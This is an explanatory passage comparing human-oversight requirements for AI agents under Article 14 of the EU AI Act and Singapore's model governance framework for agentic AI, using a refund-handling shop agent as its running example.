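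Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in a way that suits the risks, the context and the level of autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

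This is a duty to make intervention possible, and a person can fulfil it by supervising a system that acts without prior approval. The article comes closest to requiring approval in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they don't approve each step that led to the match.

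Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. An agent that answers complaints about $40 charges would probably not count as high-risk. Safin and Balta, who study agents in public administration, expect the law to have more effect there, because it reserves some decisions for officials however capable the agent is.

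Singapore addresses agents directly, but not through a law. The digital ministry's January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures to organisations. IMDA revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented on it.

The framework describes four degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, it needs approval only when something fails or at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The shop's rule that a person must approve every refund belongs to the second,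 and a rule that covered only large refunds would belong to the third.

Singapore's framework includes approval of each step as one option but does not require it. IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything agents do "impractical at scale" and recommends approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

It also recommends that organisations regularly audit human oversight and monitor how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, but an employee who approves each refund within a second has almost certainly not compared the two payments.
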